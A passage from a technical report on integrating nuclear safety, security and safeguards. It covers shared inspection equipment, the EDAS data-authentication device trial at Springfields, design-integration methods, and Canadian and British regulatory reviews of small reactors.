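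Sharing equipment at Rokkasho was difficult and expensive. Most of the installed systems were designed with little or no authentication, and adding it later raised their cost significantly. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have separate measuring systems wherever possible. They think it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment, although lack of space will always force some sharing.

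They do not compare costs, and part of the extra expense came from adding authentication late. Their experience is therefore stronger evidence against retrofitting than against sharing equipment designed to be shared from the start.

### J-MOX

J-MOX, a second plant on the same site, offers a partial test of earlier planning. It is to turn plutonium-bearing powder from Rokkasho into fuel for ordinary reactors, with a capacity of up to 130 tonnes of heavy metal (uranium and plutonium) a year. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes the safeguards plan as it stood in 2024. The fully automated plant would have more than 20 unattended systems for measuring nuclear material and more than 50 cameras, all sending data to a central server.

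The IAEA, the Japanese authorities and the operator divide the development and ownership of the equipment. They formed a joint technical committee in early 2006, more than four years before construction began. The committee reviews the requirements, designs and test results for each shared system before work moves to the next stage. The partners also agreed on standard components and software, so that systems from different suppliers would fit together.

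The operator's system for measuring plutonium left in the glove boxes would also serve the inspectorates, but in 2024 the IAEA had not yet decided how to split the signals securely and authenticate them. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States was developing the system under contract to the operator, and the IAEA had asked to work with the same laboratory on a joint-use method. Sharing a laboratory should make the two designs more compatible, but it also makes an outside vulnerability study more important.

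The project's schedule also complicates buying equipment. Construction stopped in 2011 after the Fukushima accident, and work on the main building resumed only in September 2022. Nobody may install equipment, including the IAEA's, until Japan's nuclear regulator completes the relevant safety reviews. Instruments delivered too early may deteriorate in storage, and their software may be out of date before the plant opens. The risk is lower for cameras because the IAEA can send them to other facilities and replace them later. Safeguards designers therefore need to decide early where the equipment and cables will go, but may do better to buy some electronics late.

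### Copying operator data at Springfields

An inspectorate can take a secure copy of an instrument's output instead of sharing the whole instrument. Sandia National Laboratories developed a device to do this and tested it with Euratom, which runs the European Union's own safeguards inspections. The trial at Westinghouse's Springfields fuel factory in the United Kingdom ended in November 2015, according to Thomas and Hymel (2016), in *AS41*.

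The device is a box less than 10 centimetres long that fits into the cable between a sensor and the operator's computer. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, explain how it works:

1. The operator's signal wires run straight through the box, so the signal still gets through if the box loses power.
2. A circuit beside the wires senses the signal and makes a copy.
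3. An electrical barrier lets the copy pass toward the inspectors but lets nothing back.
4. A small processor adds the time, then signs and encrypts the copy.
5. The inspectors' computer decrypts the data and checks the signature.

At Springfields, engineers fitted one box to a barcode scanner and another to a scale where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment, enter and leave the factory. Over nine months the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighings. In *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, Thomas, Hymel and colleagues compared the copies with the operator's records and found that every one matched. The operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

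If errors are independent, 1,361 events without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.2 percent. That rate is low enough for many purposes, but one wrong character in a barcode could make a cylinder appear to be missing. Inspectors would have to check such a case against other records before treating it as suspicious.

The trial tested whether the data could be copied, but it did not test whether the system could resist cheating. The box on the scale received its data from the operator's weighing terminal, so a falsified weight from that terminal would have reached the inspectors with a valid signature. Connecting the box closer to the sensor would reduce this risk, but the inspectorate and the operator had agreed to take the data from the terminal.

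Delayed disclosure cannot work in this arrangement because the operator sees the reading as soon as it reaches its own computer. The copy may show that someone later changed a record, but it does not give inspectors a second measurement whose error the operator does not know. The developers therefore present the device as a complement to independent instruments.

Inspectors also need context to interpret the numbers, because a single weighing does not show whether a cylinder is arriving or leaving, or whether it is full. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues explain in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that patterns emerge as the same barcodes reappear. If a cylinder weighs 3,000 kilograms at one weighing and 800 at the next, it probably arrived full and left nearly empty. With enough such pairs, inspectors can estimate how much uranium the factory processes. The operator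 may consider that estimate commercially sensitive, even if no single weighing is.

*EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) lists the faults that the trial exposed. The clock reset whenever the box lost power, which made the time stamps unreliable. The box could not detect that someone had unplugged the operator's cable, and its secret keys needed a tamper-indicating enclosure. The next version had a battery-backed clock, reported a disconnected cable, and could destroy its keys within about 50 microseconds of detecting tampering.

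The parts for this version cost roughly $370 per box in a batch of ten. An inspectorate would also have to pay for installation, vulnerability studies and staff to interpret the data, which would probably cost far more.

### Crane and scale data at encapsulation plants

Data from cranes and scales could be especially useful where spent fuel is loaded into a disposal canister and can no longer be seen. Finch and colleagues propose sharing data from the cranes, hoists and transporters at an encapsulation plant based on Sweden's design. The operator needs these machines anyway, and a record of weights and movements is unlikely to be sensitive there.

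Inspectors would compare the weight and direction of each lift with the declared sequence of work. If an assembly weighs 300 kilograms, a canister missing one will be 300 kilograms too light, and a supposedly empty cask hiding it will be 300 kilograms too heavy. Inspectors would receive the data almost in real time, so they could ask questions before the operator welded the lid.

Weight cannot distinguish fuel from a steel dummy of the same mass. It is also a poor test for one missing rod, which might weigh 3 kilograms in a canister of many tonnes. The shared data would therefore help inspectors track fuel they had already measured, but could not replace that measurement.

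The operator could also adjust the crane's scale to hide a difference. Inspectors can check for this by having the crane lift a sealed test weight at times the operator cannot predict. They might also use a second, different test weight, in case someone has programmed the scale to recognize the first.

### Sending data out of the plant

Remote transmission reduces the need for visits, but it could give an attacker a way in or reveal where nuclear material is. Digital signatures let inspectors detect altered data, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading it, but neither stops an intruder who gains control of a computer at one end of the connection. Security therefore also depends on which way data can travel over the connection.

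| Connection | Benefit for inspectors | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | Recordings are available on visits | A failed camera may go unnoticed until then |
| Outgoing data only | Current data and fault reports | Technicians have to visit to install updates |
| Two-way encrypted connection | Remote repairs and updates | An attacker might use it to enter |

Tolk and colleagues favour a two-way connection where the operator agrees, since it may let the IAEA maintain equipment remotely. This is convenient for inspectors, but it makes the plant's security depend partly on the IAEA's computers. A one-way connection that only sends data out should be enough for most monitoring, and technicians could install updates during visits they have to make anyway.

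Keeping the safeguards network separate limits the damage from an intrusion. After their experience at Rokkasho, Ehinger and Johnson recommend no physical connection between the inspectors' data system and any system that operates the plant. An intruder could then disrupt the cameras and detectors but could not use that network to reach a pump or a valve. Shared instruments make this separation harder because their signals have to reach both systems. One option is a device that copies the signals in one direction only.

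Encryption creates a further conflict because the IAEA has to encrypt data it does not want the operator to see, but the plant's security staff then cannot check what leaves their site. They might worry that the equipment is also sending out commercial secrets or the positions of guards. The partners can inspect the design before sealing the equipment and restrict where it can send data. Where the IAEA does not need to hide the readings from the operator, it could also sign them but leave them unencrypted inside the plant, so that security staff could read them before encrypting them for transmission off site.

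Sending location data late can protect a fuel shipment. Inspectors seldom need to know a truck's position at every moment, so the equipment could store the signed record and send it after the truck arrives. However, inspectors would then learn of a diversion on the road hours after it happened.

### Keeping safeguards faults away from safety equipment

A fault in safeguards equipment must not disturb anything the plant needs for safety. A short circuit in an inspector's box, for example, should not stop a temperature signal from reaching the control room.

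The Springfields project turned this principle into requirements for the operator's signal lines. Thomas and colleagues list them: the box must not affect the signal during normal operation or when it fails, inspectors must not be able to send anything into the line, and the operator must be able to bypass the box at any time. To check whether the box affected the signal, the developers compared the signal with the box attached, removed and switched off. They also tried to send data backward from the box, and none reached the operator's line. The prototypes passed, but the Springfields trial used only a barcode scanner and a scale. It did not show that the device would be acceptable on a reactor's safety instruments, which have to meet stricter standards.

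To protect the operator's signal, the box that makes the inspectors' copy may not send anything into the operator's line. A computer receiving data can often detect an error and ask for the message again, but the box cannot make that request. If it misreads a character, the mistake stays in the copy. A second instrument can help catch the mistake, for example when a cylinder's weight does not match the barcode.

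Designers can avoid the risk altogether by not using safety signals for safeguards. At Rokkasho, the operator's sensors track vials through the sample tubes and help to deal with jams safely. The inspectorates installed their own detectors at important points in the same tubes instead of relying on the operator's. This duplicates some equipment, but a fault in the inspectors' electronics cannot disable the operator's sensors, and the operator can repair them without waiting for an inspector.

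A dishonest operator could also use the right to bypass the box as an excuse to disconnect it. Inspectors can learn from an automatic report of the disconnection when the gap began, but not whether the emergency was real. They can compare the time with alarm records and then remeasure the material if they can still reach it.

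## Methods for finding conflicts during design

Shared instruments at Rokkasho became much more expensive because authentication was added late. Several groups have proposed ways to find such conflicts during design. The IAEA working group of national regulators describes three: a three-step procedure from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the bow-tie diagram and the objective provision tree. The regulators consider all three mainly conceptual and think they only partly integrate safety, security and safeguards. Sandia National Laboratories uses a fourth method, which comes from systems theory.

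| Method | What designers start with | What they get | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step integration | Requirements and a preliminary design for each discipline | A revised design | Conflicts between security and safeguards, until the last step |
| Bow-tie diagram | One harmful event | Its causes, its consequences and the measures against them | Measures that hinder one another |
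| Objective provision tree | A safety function, such as cooling | A list of what protects that function | Side effects, timing and, so far, safeguards |
| Systems-theory analysis | A map of who controls what | A list of dangerous decisions and their causes | Which dangers matter most |

### Propose, check and revise

Scott Demuth and Faris Badwan of Los Alamos devised their procedure for stores of used reactor fuel. As the IAEA working group describes it, designers begin by collecting the requirements of each discipline and working out how they are related. Then they take three steps:

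1. They combine the country's own material accounting system with what IAEA inspectors need, which gives a single safeguards design.
2. They fit the safety design together with the security design and, separately, with the safeguards design.
3. They merge the two results into one design for all three disciplines.

Safety is central because its requirements are the most complex. At each step, designers propose a safety feature and check whether the security design still works. If it doesn't, they change the feature and check again. They repeat this process between the preliminary and final designs until the design meets every objective at the lowest risk and cost they can achieve.

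Suppose a storage building needs an air duct to cool the fuel casks. The security team objects that someone could push explosives through the duct, so the engineers add steel baffles. The baffles slow the air, so the engineers enlarge the duct, and the security team approves the new version. The safeguards team then finds that the larger duct blocks a camera's view of the casks. Moving the duct means checking the cooling and the security again.

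Such late surprises are likely because designers bring the security and safeguards designs together only in the third step, after adjusting each to safety. Some conflicts between the two hardly involve safety. For example, inspectors may want a data link out of the building that security staff oppose, and designers following this order would discover that conflict last. The procedure also has no rule for choosing which requirement to relax if the loop never converges.

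Badwan and Demuth (2014), in *Application of Framework for Integrating Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3Ss) into Design*, tried part of the procedure on a generic fuel store under US rules. They looked for a system that served both security and safeguards, and chose the controls at entrances and exits. They took performance levels for the detectors from NRC guides. A doorway radiation monitor, for instance, should detect half a gram of plutonium inside 3 millimetres of brass with 90 percent confidence and a false alarm rate below 0.1 percent.

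They found two design criteria that served both purposes. People leaving should pass both a metal detector and a radiation monitor, and nobody should be able to hand an object around either one. A thief could wrap plutonium in metal to block its radiation, but the metal detector could then find the wrapping. With these criteria written down, designers can compare the cost of different detector numbers, locations and staffing levels.

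Badwan and Demuth concluded that early integration had "very limited benefits" for a used fuel store. Safeguards there consist mostly of counting and watching separate items, and operators already know how to control access. They expected substantial benefits at reprocessing plants, which fits the later accounts of expensive retrofits at Rokkasho.

Their trial is weak evidence about conflicts among all three disciplines because it left out the integration with safety, and because what they call safeguards is mainly the US rules on material control and accounting, which protect against theft by employees. Both halves of the example therefore deal with people stealing from the operator. The example hardly covers the case of an inspector who has reason to distrust the operator and the state.

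### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram has one harmful event in the middle, such as the loss of cooling in a spent fuel pool. Analysts draw the possible causes on the left and the possible consequences on the right. They write measures that should prevent the event between the causes and the event, and measures that should limit the harm between the event and the consequences. The causes on a single diagram can include an earthquake, a broken pump and sabotage.

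According to the IAEA working group, several high-risk industries already use bow-tie diagrams to manage risks, and the NRC has proposed a version that covers both accidents and attacks. The developer's specialists use the available evidence to decide how much protection they can claim for each measure. The regulators like that the diagrams give a complete picture of risks, but they note that a bow-tie helps people understand the risk in a design without helping them develop the design.

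Analysts can also easily overlook measures that hinder one another. The left side of the diagram shows a locked door that keeps a saboteur away from the pool's pumps, and the right side shows an operator opening an emergency water valve by hand. If the valve is behind the same door, the lock delays the operator, but the diagram shows both the lock and the valve as protection, with no line between them.

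A team could look for such cases by comparing every measure with every other. For *n* measures, the number of comparisons is

*n × (n − 1) ÷ 2*

Ten measures require 45 pairwise comparisons, which would take less than four hours at five minutes each. Forty measures require 780, which would take 65 hours. That is feasible for one diagram, but a plant would need many diagrams.

Safeguards fit the diagram poorly. If the harmful event is the state removing fuel, the cause is a government decision that locks at the plant cannot prevent, and the consequences depend largely on other governments.

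### Objective provision trees

The safety specialists of the Generation IV International Forum (GIF) use objective provision trees to check defence in depth. Each tree covers one level of defence and one safety function, such as removing heat from the fuel. It lists the challenges to that function, the mechanisms that could cause each challenge, and the provisions that prevent or limit each mechanism. The IAEA counts procedures, training, safety culture and staff availability as provisions, as well as equipment. A mechanism with no provision under it shows designers a gap in the defences.

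Luca Ammirabile and Gian Luigi Fiorini adapted the tree to sabotage. The IAEA working group reproduces their example, which concerns the system that cools a reactor after shutdown. The challenge is sabotage of the path by which heat leaves the reactor, and the mechanisms are attacks from inside the plant, from outside, or both. The provisions include the response force and the operators' finding and using an undamaged cooling path. Analysts check the safety trees for such a path, and if there is none, the designers have to add one.

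The tree is therefore more useful to a designer than the bow-tie, and the regulators say it suits every stage of design. But it doesn't show whether the response force would arrive in time, or whether the spare cooling path runs through the same room as the damaged one. The side effects of a provision are also easy to miss. A locked door appears in the security tree as a provision, but its effect on the operator appears in the safety tree only if someone thinks to list "operator cannot reach the valve" as a mechanism.

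Ammirabile and Fiorini covered only safety and security, but the working group believes that analysts could extend the method to safeguards. In a simple version, the function would be continuity of knowledge, the challenge would be the loss of a camera's view, and the mechanisms would include a power cut and scaffolding in front of the lens. A second camera with its own battery would be a provision. The five levels of defence in depth are harder to apply to safeguards because they describe the course of an accident.

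### Sandia's systems-theory analysis

Sandia's researchers start from the idea that a system can fail even when every part works as intended, because the parts interact badly. They use system-theoretic process analysis, which treats a facility as a set of controllers. A controller may be a person, a computer or an organization. It gives commands, receives feedback and acts on its model of what is happening.

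Williams, Osborn and Kalinina (2018), in *System Theoretic Frameworks for Mitigating Risk Complexity in the International Transportation*, explain the main inputs. Analysts need the limits the system must stay within, a map of who controls whom, and a description of what each controller believes about the state of the system. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Analysts define the losses they want to avoid and the states that could lead to them.
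2. They draw the map of controllers, commands and feedback.
3. They go through the commands and ask what would happen if someone gave each one wrongly, too early, too late or not at all.
4. They look for reasons why a controller might do so, such as missing feedback or a mistaken belief.

In a hypothetical example, a guard can give the command "unlock the door to the hot cell". Workers may be trapped if the guard fails to give it during a fire, and a thief may get out if the guard gives it during a false alarm. If nobody records that the door was open, inspectors may no longer be sure what is inside. The technique is attractive for 3S work mainly because analysts can see all three dangers by examining one command.

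But the technique doesn't rank the dangers it finds, so a long list of them is of limited use to a designer with a fixed budget. Williams and colleagues also tried dynamic probabilistic risk assessment, which can supply some numbers. They linked three existing computer programs, one for each discipline, so that the results of one could change the inputs of the next.

Their test case was an invented rail shipment of spent fuel. A missing section of track derails the train. Agents of a state, posing as terrorists, attack it and take enough fuel for one significant quantity of plutonium. They replace the missing fuel with dummy rods, reseal the cask and set off an explosion so that the diversion looks like terrorism. The security program gave these chances that the guards would defeat the attackers:

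| | 2 guards | 4 guards | 8 guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 attackers | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 attackers | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| 7 attackers | 19% | 65% | 93% |

A security analyst who ignored the derailment might assume that all eight guards were fit to fight and give them a 93 percent chance against seven attackers. If the crash had injured six of them, the chance would be 19 percent. The severity of the crash also affects how quickly attackers can reach the cask and how long it takes to send the cask back for inspection. Small differences in the table mean little, since two guards did slightly better against five attackers than against three.

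The linked programs can reproduce an interaction only if analysts have written it into the rules connecting the programs. It would therefore make sense to use the systems-theory analysis to look for interactions and the linked programs to estimate how much the most worrying ones matter.

Sandia's researchers later sorted interactions into four types. *A Systems-Theoretic Framing for an Integrated Nuclear Energy Safety, Safeguards, and Security* (Williams, Cipiti and Evans, 2021) matches each type with a design goal. Designers should eliminate or reconcile conflicts, exploit "leverage points" (roughly, synergies), and where possible decouple systems that depend on each other. The fourth type is the gap, a danger that none of the disciplines has dealt with. The paper gives the example of the established method for identifying vital areas, which assumes an operating plant with a finished safety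 assessment. Designers of a new reactor therefore have no version they can use early, when moving a room is still cheap.

### The pebble-bed case study

GIF tried a more direct approach by having specialists search one reactor design for interfaces. Renda and colleagues describe a team of 20 researchers from 11 organizations, who had two years for the project. The researchers came from GIF's groups on safety, on proliferation resistance and physical protection, and on very-high-temperature reactors.

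Idaho National Laboratory supplied the design, a notional reactor called GPBR-200 that produces 200 megawatts of heat. Its core is a cylinder 1.2 metres in radius and about 8.9 metres high, filled with graphite pebbles 6 centimetres across. Each pebble contains uranium in tiny coated particles. Helium at about 60 times atmospheric pressure flows between the pebbles and carries the heat to a steam generator.

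The core holds about 200,000 pebbles, according to *Gen-IV Proliferation Resistance & Physical Protection Working Group Activities* (Cipiti, 2026). Machines feed them in at the top and remove them at the bottom while the reactor is running. A station then measures each pebble's burnup (how much of its fuel the reactor has used), and the pebble goes either back to the core or to storage. Although the pebbles are separate objects, they are so numerous and move so often that accounting for them resembles accounting for a powder.

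The team wrote a short description of the plant for each discipline, covering only what it needed to find interfaces.

- **Safety.** The team listed the places that contain radioactive material and the barriers around each. For fuel in the core, these are the particle coatings, the graphite, the helium circuit and the building. For a stored pebble, the storage tank replaces the helium circuit. The list also includes radioactive dust.
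- **Security.** The team followed a standard procedure: define what needs protection and from whom, choose the means of detection, delay and response, test the paths an attacker might take, and redesign where the protection is weak.
- **Safeguards.** The team arranged the information as in the questionnaire that the IAEA uses to collect design information. It divided the plant into three accounting areas, for fresh fuel, for the reactor with its burnup station, and for spent and broken fuel. Staff can count items in the stores but not in the core.

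The team then searched for interfaces between one pair of disciplines at a time. It started with security, which has obvious links to safety through sabotage and to safeguards through theft. The team's mix of specialists also made security the easiest place to start. By the 2024 paper, the team had made a preliminary search for interfaces between security and each of the other two disciplines, but had not yet reported on those between safety and safeguards.

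For safety and security, Renda and colleagues recommend keeping all important safety equipment inside the reactor building and off its outside walls. They also recommend using different kinds of safety systems and separating them. The most critical control computers may need complete isolation from other networks. This advice is sensible, but most of it would apply to any reactor, and a designer might reach it without a 20-person study.

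The security and safeguards findings are more specific to pebbles. The handling system counts pebbles but cannot tell one from another. The burnup measurements help determine how much plutonium and other heavy elements each storage canister contains. Renda and colleagues add that a measurement system that improves security could minimize the need for international safeguards. That is doubtful, because a state's own accounts cannot replace independent checks on that state.

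van der Ende, Ammirabile and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of 3S Interfaces in a Generation IV Advanced Modular Reactor*, summarize the outcome of the finished exercise, which was meant to yield guidelines that do not depend on the type of reactor. In the announcement of a webinar on the results, GIF (2025) traces conflicts and synergies to the shared use of space, time and resources, particularly in compact reactors.

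This explanation covers conflicts that fall outside Sanders and colleagues' two kinds of access, such as an emergency exit that weakens a security barrier, which is a case of shared space. Designers can also use documents they already have to check for sharing. The floor plan shows which rooms several teams want, the operating schedule shows when teams need the same crane, and the staffing plan shows who has two jobs at once.

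### How closely to track a pebble

Williams and colleagues explained that security staff care about every spent pebble as a possible source of contamination, while inspectors can count whole canisters. Renda and colleagues write that theft is not a significant concern for this type of reactor, but they are considering a thief who wants to make a nuclear explosive and would need a great many pebbles.

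A counting error of 0.1 percent in a core of 200,000 pebbles amounts to 200 pebbles. If 2,000 pebbles make up a significant quantity, inspectors would see the error as a tenth of that amount, while security staff could see it as 200 separate thefts.

Cipiti points out that plant operators must measure the burnup of every spent pebble to control the process, regardless of safeguards or security requirements. This gives designers three main options.

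| Tracking method | Inspectors | Plant operators | Security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count sealed canisters | Probably enough | Does not show which pebbles to reuse | Could miss a pebble taken before the canister was sealed |
| Count each pebble and measure its burnup | Also indicates the plutonium in each canister | Enough | Can show that one is missing, if the counters are very accurate |
| Give each pebble an identity | More than they need | Requires marks that survive years in the core | Shows which one is missing |

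Counting each pebble and measuring its burnup looks like the best choice, since the plant needs the burnup station anyway. The difficulty is the accuracy that security staff would want. Suppose that 200 pebbles a day go into storage and that a counter at each end of the pipe makes one mistake in 10,000. The two counters would disagree on average

*2 × 200 × 1/10,000 = 0.04*

times a day, or once every 25 days, even if nobody had taken anything. If staff had to search the pipes each time, they would receive a radiation dose and might have to stop the fuel handling system. Counters that made one mistake in a million would disagree only about once in seven years, but might cost much more.

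Radiation detectors at every exit from the shielded area would probably be cheaper. A spent pebble is so radioactive that it would be hard to carry past a detector unnoticed. If the counters disagreed but no detector had sounded, staff could check the records and cameras before sending anyone in. A counter might register two pieces of a broken pebble as two pebbles, so the plant could weigh broken pebbles instead of counting them.

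Inspectors may want the burnup data too, even if they only need to count canisters. A state seeking plutonium better suited to weapons could take pebbles out of the core early, and unusually low burnup would be a sign of this. If inspectors used the data, the burnup station would become joint-use equipment and need seals and authentication.

Sharing the station could also slow the plant down. Suppose that 2,000 pebbles leave the core each day, most of them to go back in. At 30 seconds per measurement, one station can handle

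*86,400 ÷ 30 = 2,880*

pebbles a day. If inspectors needed 60 seconds for a more precise result, it could handle only 1,440, and pebbles would pile up. The designer could add a second station, which takes up space in a compact building. Or inspectors could make the longer measurement on a random sample, choosing each pebble only when it arrives so that the operator cannot prepare for it.

### All three together or pairs first

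Sandia's researchers have argued for analyzing safety, security and safeguards together. According to Williams and colleagues, specialists in the three disciplines worked separately in the past because large plants spread their functions over many buildings, regulations kept duties apart, and research sponsors paid for only one subject at a time. A small reactor puts these functions in a small space and, with only tens of people on site, may be unable to keep a separate staff for each discipline.

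Separate safety and security studies can miss interactions between the two. *System Studies for Global Nuclear Assurance & Security* (Williams, Osborn and Cohn, 2018) provides an example, perhaps unintentionally, in its analysis of a hypothetical plant with two small reactors. The safety simulations showed that radioactive material would take about 20 hours to escape even without the passive cooling system, so an immediate outside response might not be necessary if the containment was intact. The security analysis of the same plant concluded that relying only on outside responders was insufficient. However, it counted an attack as successful as soon as anyone broke into a control room, and the safety results had cast doubt on that kind of assumption.

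In their table of interactions, separating the two sets of safety equipment affects all three disciplines. It helps both safety and security, but it also makes the layout larger and more complicated, so a state could more easily steer inspectors around a hidden section. A team that looked only at safety and security would record a synergy and miss the conflict with safeguards.

Renda's team and Cipiti favour considering the disciplines in pairs as a practical starting point. Renda and colleagues agree that a fully integrated approach would be ideal, but say that reactor designers know safety well, security much less and safeguards hardly at all. Changing that would take many years, and by then the new reactors' designs would be settled. It is quicker to introduce security and safeguards through their links with safety. Cipiti calls designing for all three at once "excellent in theory" but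 says that in many cases the pairs matter more in the design process. Many conflicts involve only two disciplines, such as those between emergency exits and access control, or between fuel measurements and the radiation dose to technicians.

The two sides overlap. Cipiti also co-wrote the 2021 paper that argues for integration, and Renda's team planned to follow its pairwise analyses with a step to identify interfaces among all three fields. Williams, Osborn and Cohn began with separate safety, safeguards and security studies and then compared them.

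Specialists in safety and safeguards would also have found the problem of the hidden section by comparing notes, though someone would still have had to weigh it against the benefit to security. A shortage is harder to find by comparing disciplines in pairs. Suppose an equipment room has 10 square metres of usable floor and each discipline needs 4. Any two would fit, because together they need 8 square metres, but all three need 12. Each pair of specialists would approve the room, and the shortage would become apparent only during installation.

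GIF's findings on space, time and resources suggest that designers could search for conflicts between two of the three fields at a time, then add up all the demands on each room, crane, measuring station and member of staff. This would take much less work than a full joint analysis and would catch shortages that the pairwise search misses. It would not catch more complicated interactions, such as the chain from derailment to diversion in Sandia's rail shipment.

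Nobody has shown which approach finds more conflicts, because the published trials all used designs that exist only on paper. Badwan and Demuth worked on a generic storage facility, GIF on a notional reactor, and Sandia on an invented plant and an invented shipment. GIF's *Guidance Document for Integrated Safety Assessment Methodology* applies the objective provision tree to JSFR, a Japanese sodium-cooled reactor that was never built. Williams and colleagues call their table of interactions preliminary and mostly qualitative, and the 2021 paper presents its cases as demonstrations, not as "comprehensive proof". Osborn, Byrum and colleagues reviewed the available methods and tools in *Integration of Safety, Security, and Safeguards During Design and Operations* and still saw a need to understand the interactions better.

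Cipiti says GIF's next study may be of a lead-cooled reactor. That would test whether the guidelines work for a different technology, but not whether they predict the problems that builders and inspectors run into. To test that, researchers could use an existing plant. They could give the early drawings of Olkiluoto 3 to two teams that did not know its history, and ask one to consider the three disciplines in pairs and the other to consider all three together. They could compare how many of the known problems each team found, including the badly placed seals, how many false alarms it raised and how many hours it needed.

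## How regulators review the three together

Designers can apply these methods themselves, but a regulator has to accept the result. The Canadian and British regulators offer to review a reactor design years before anyone applies to build it, so a vendor can get feedback from one organization on safety, security and safeguards while the design is still easy to change.

### Canada's vendor design review

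The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) reviews a design if the vendor requests a review and signs a service agreement. Under CNSC's *REGDOC-3.5.4, Pre-Licensing Review of a Vendor's Reactor Design*, the vendor submits its design rules, the requirements for important systems, an early safety analysis and a plan for unfinished research. CNSC staff compare these with Canadian requirements in 19 focus areas, from the reactor core to decommissioning.

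Focus area 15 combines robustness, safeguards and security. Robustness means buildings and systems can withstand external events and threats, and it includes controlling access to important equipment, particularly control rooms. The first two phases of the review take about 14,500 hours. CNSC does not break this down by focus area, but an equal split would give area 15 about 760 hours for its three subjects.

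A locked emergency exit would fall into at least three focus areas. Area 15 covers access control, area 13 (radiation protection) covers workers' evacuation routes, and area 12 covers the fire resistance of doors. CNSC reports its findings area by area, and its guide does not describe a step for comparing them, so one specialist could approve a lock that another would object to. Colleagues may well notice the conflict, and a vendor could make that more likely by proposing interfaces as an extra focus area.

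The most serious finding is a "fundamental barrier" to licensing, a shortcoming that could put the public, workers or the environment at significant risk and has no clear solution, or none likely to be ready in time. The definition suits safety better than safeguards, because denying an inspector access to the fuel does not directly injure anyone. A safeguards problem could still qualify as a breach of Canadian requirements. A design that is too complicated to operate also counts as a barrier under CNSC's approach, which should discourage vendors from resolving every conflict by adding locks, overrides and alarms.

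The vendor decides what to do about smaller gaps. CNSC does not certify the design, and the result does not bind the commissioners who later decide on a licence. CNSC publishes only an executive summary.

Nuclear Engineering International reports on a completed review of GE Hitachi's BWRX-300, a boiling water reactor of about 300 megawatts. CNSC staff began the review in 2019, took three years and examined more than 200 documents. They found no fundamental barriers, although some technical areas needed more work. The full report is confidential, so outsiders cannot see how the staff handled any conflicts between disciplines.

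### Britain's generic design assessment

Britain has reviewed the same reactor more openly. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) works alongside the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales, which assess environmental protection. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300 Step 2 Summary Report* (2025) describes a year of work by inspectors across 21 technical topics. The vendor, now called GE Vernova Hitachi, submitted more than 280 documents, including a combined case for safety, security, safeguards and the environment. ONR also exchanged findings with CNSC and the NRC.

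The British steps resemble the Canadian phases, although they do not match exactly.

| Stage | What reviewers want to know | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, phase 1 | Does the vendor intend to meet Canadian requirements? | 8 to 12 months |
| Canada, phase 2 | Is there a fundamental barrier to a licence? | 12 to 18 months |
| Canada, phase 3 | Would chosen parts of the design satisfy a construction licence? | Varies, possibly several years |
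| Britain, step 1 | What will the review cover, and when? | About 11 months for the BWRX-300 |
| Britain, step 2 | Could anything prevent construction? | 12 months for the BWRX-300 |
| Britain, step 3 | Does a detailed sample of the evidence support the design? | The BWRX-300 vendor has no plans for it |

Inspectors consult one another across topics. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300* (2025) includes a volume on sabotage, whose author asked accident specialists about the vendor's claims for passive safety systems and asked civil engineers whether the walls would resist an attack or contain a release. These exchanges help inspectors find interfaces between disciplines, though ONR still judges each discipline against its own principles.

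ONR's most serious finding is a "fundamental shortfall", which could prevent it from permitting construction. For less serious problems, it can issue a "regulatory observation", which the vendor must produce a plan to resolve. The BWRX-300 had no fundamental shortfalls and three regulatory observations, which concerned the diversity of the control systems, decommissioning, and coolant leaks that valves could not isolate. None was about a conflict among safety, security and safeguards.

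Safeguards are the newest part of the British review. ONR took over the national system of material accounting in January 2021, after the United Kingdom left the European Union. In the safeguards volume on the BWRX-300, the inspector notes that ONR's main guide for vendors contains few references to safeguards and that the more detailed guide, from 2019, needs updating.

### The compact Holtec SMR-300

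ONR came closer to a real interface problem in its review of the Holtec SMR-300, a plant with two pressurized water reactors of about 320 megawatts each. According to the Environment Agency, the review began in October 2023 and ended on 31 March 2026. Each reactor is inside a steel containment structure with its steam generator, spent fuel pool and passive safety systems. A second structure of steel and concrete surrounds the first.

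The safeguards volume of ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Holtec SMR-300* (2025) warns that the plant's compact layout may hinder inspectors' access and affect how easily the plant can accommodate cameras and equipment for sending data off site. The inspector raised this as something to consider, not as a formal finding, and saw no fundamental shortfall. Holtec has adopted a design principle requiring the layout to provide the services safeguards equipment needs, such as an uninterruptible power supply.

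Parts of this layout were also chosen for security reasons. According to ONR's volume on protective security, Holtec put the spent fuel pool below ground in the middle of the containment structure, so that the pool shares no wall with the outer boundary. The control room is also below ground. ONR's security inspector was satisfied with these choices because they make attacks from outside harder.

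The security benefit and the safeguards concern both involve the spent fuel pool, although ONR does not connect them. Operators usually restrict entry to a containment building while the reactor is running, so inspectors might depend on cameras for months. The camera cables would have to pass through the containment wall, and repairs to a failed camera might have to wait until the next shutdown. Holtec could reduce these problems by choosing camera positions and cable routes now.

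ONR can consider possible safeguards measures, but the IAEA has to judge whether those measures and the layout are good enough for international inspectors. Under Britain's voluntary agreement, the IAEA may never select the plant for inspection, so the question is not very urgent there. It would be more urgent for a buyer in a country without nuclear weapons, where safeguards would be compulsory. A vendor with customers in several countries should therefore not treat a favourable British result as proof that its design is easy to inspect.

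### The regulators' common positions

The working group of national regulators cited throughout the earlier sections belongs to the SMR Regulators' Forum, which regulators formed in 2014 to discuss small modular reactors. The group's 2023 report, hosted by the IAEA, contains 28 common positions. Six are about safety and security, ten about safety and safeguards, four about security and safeguards, and eight about all three. Safety and safeguards, the pair with the most positions, is one that Sanders and colleagues had found to be among the least studied.

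Several positions would affect the drawings directly:

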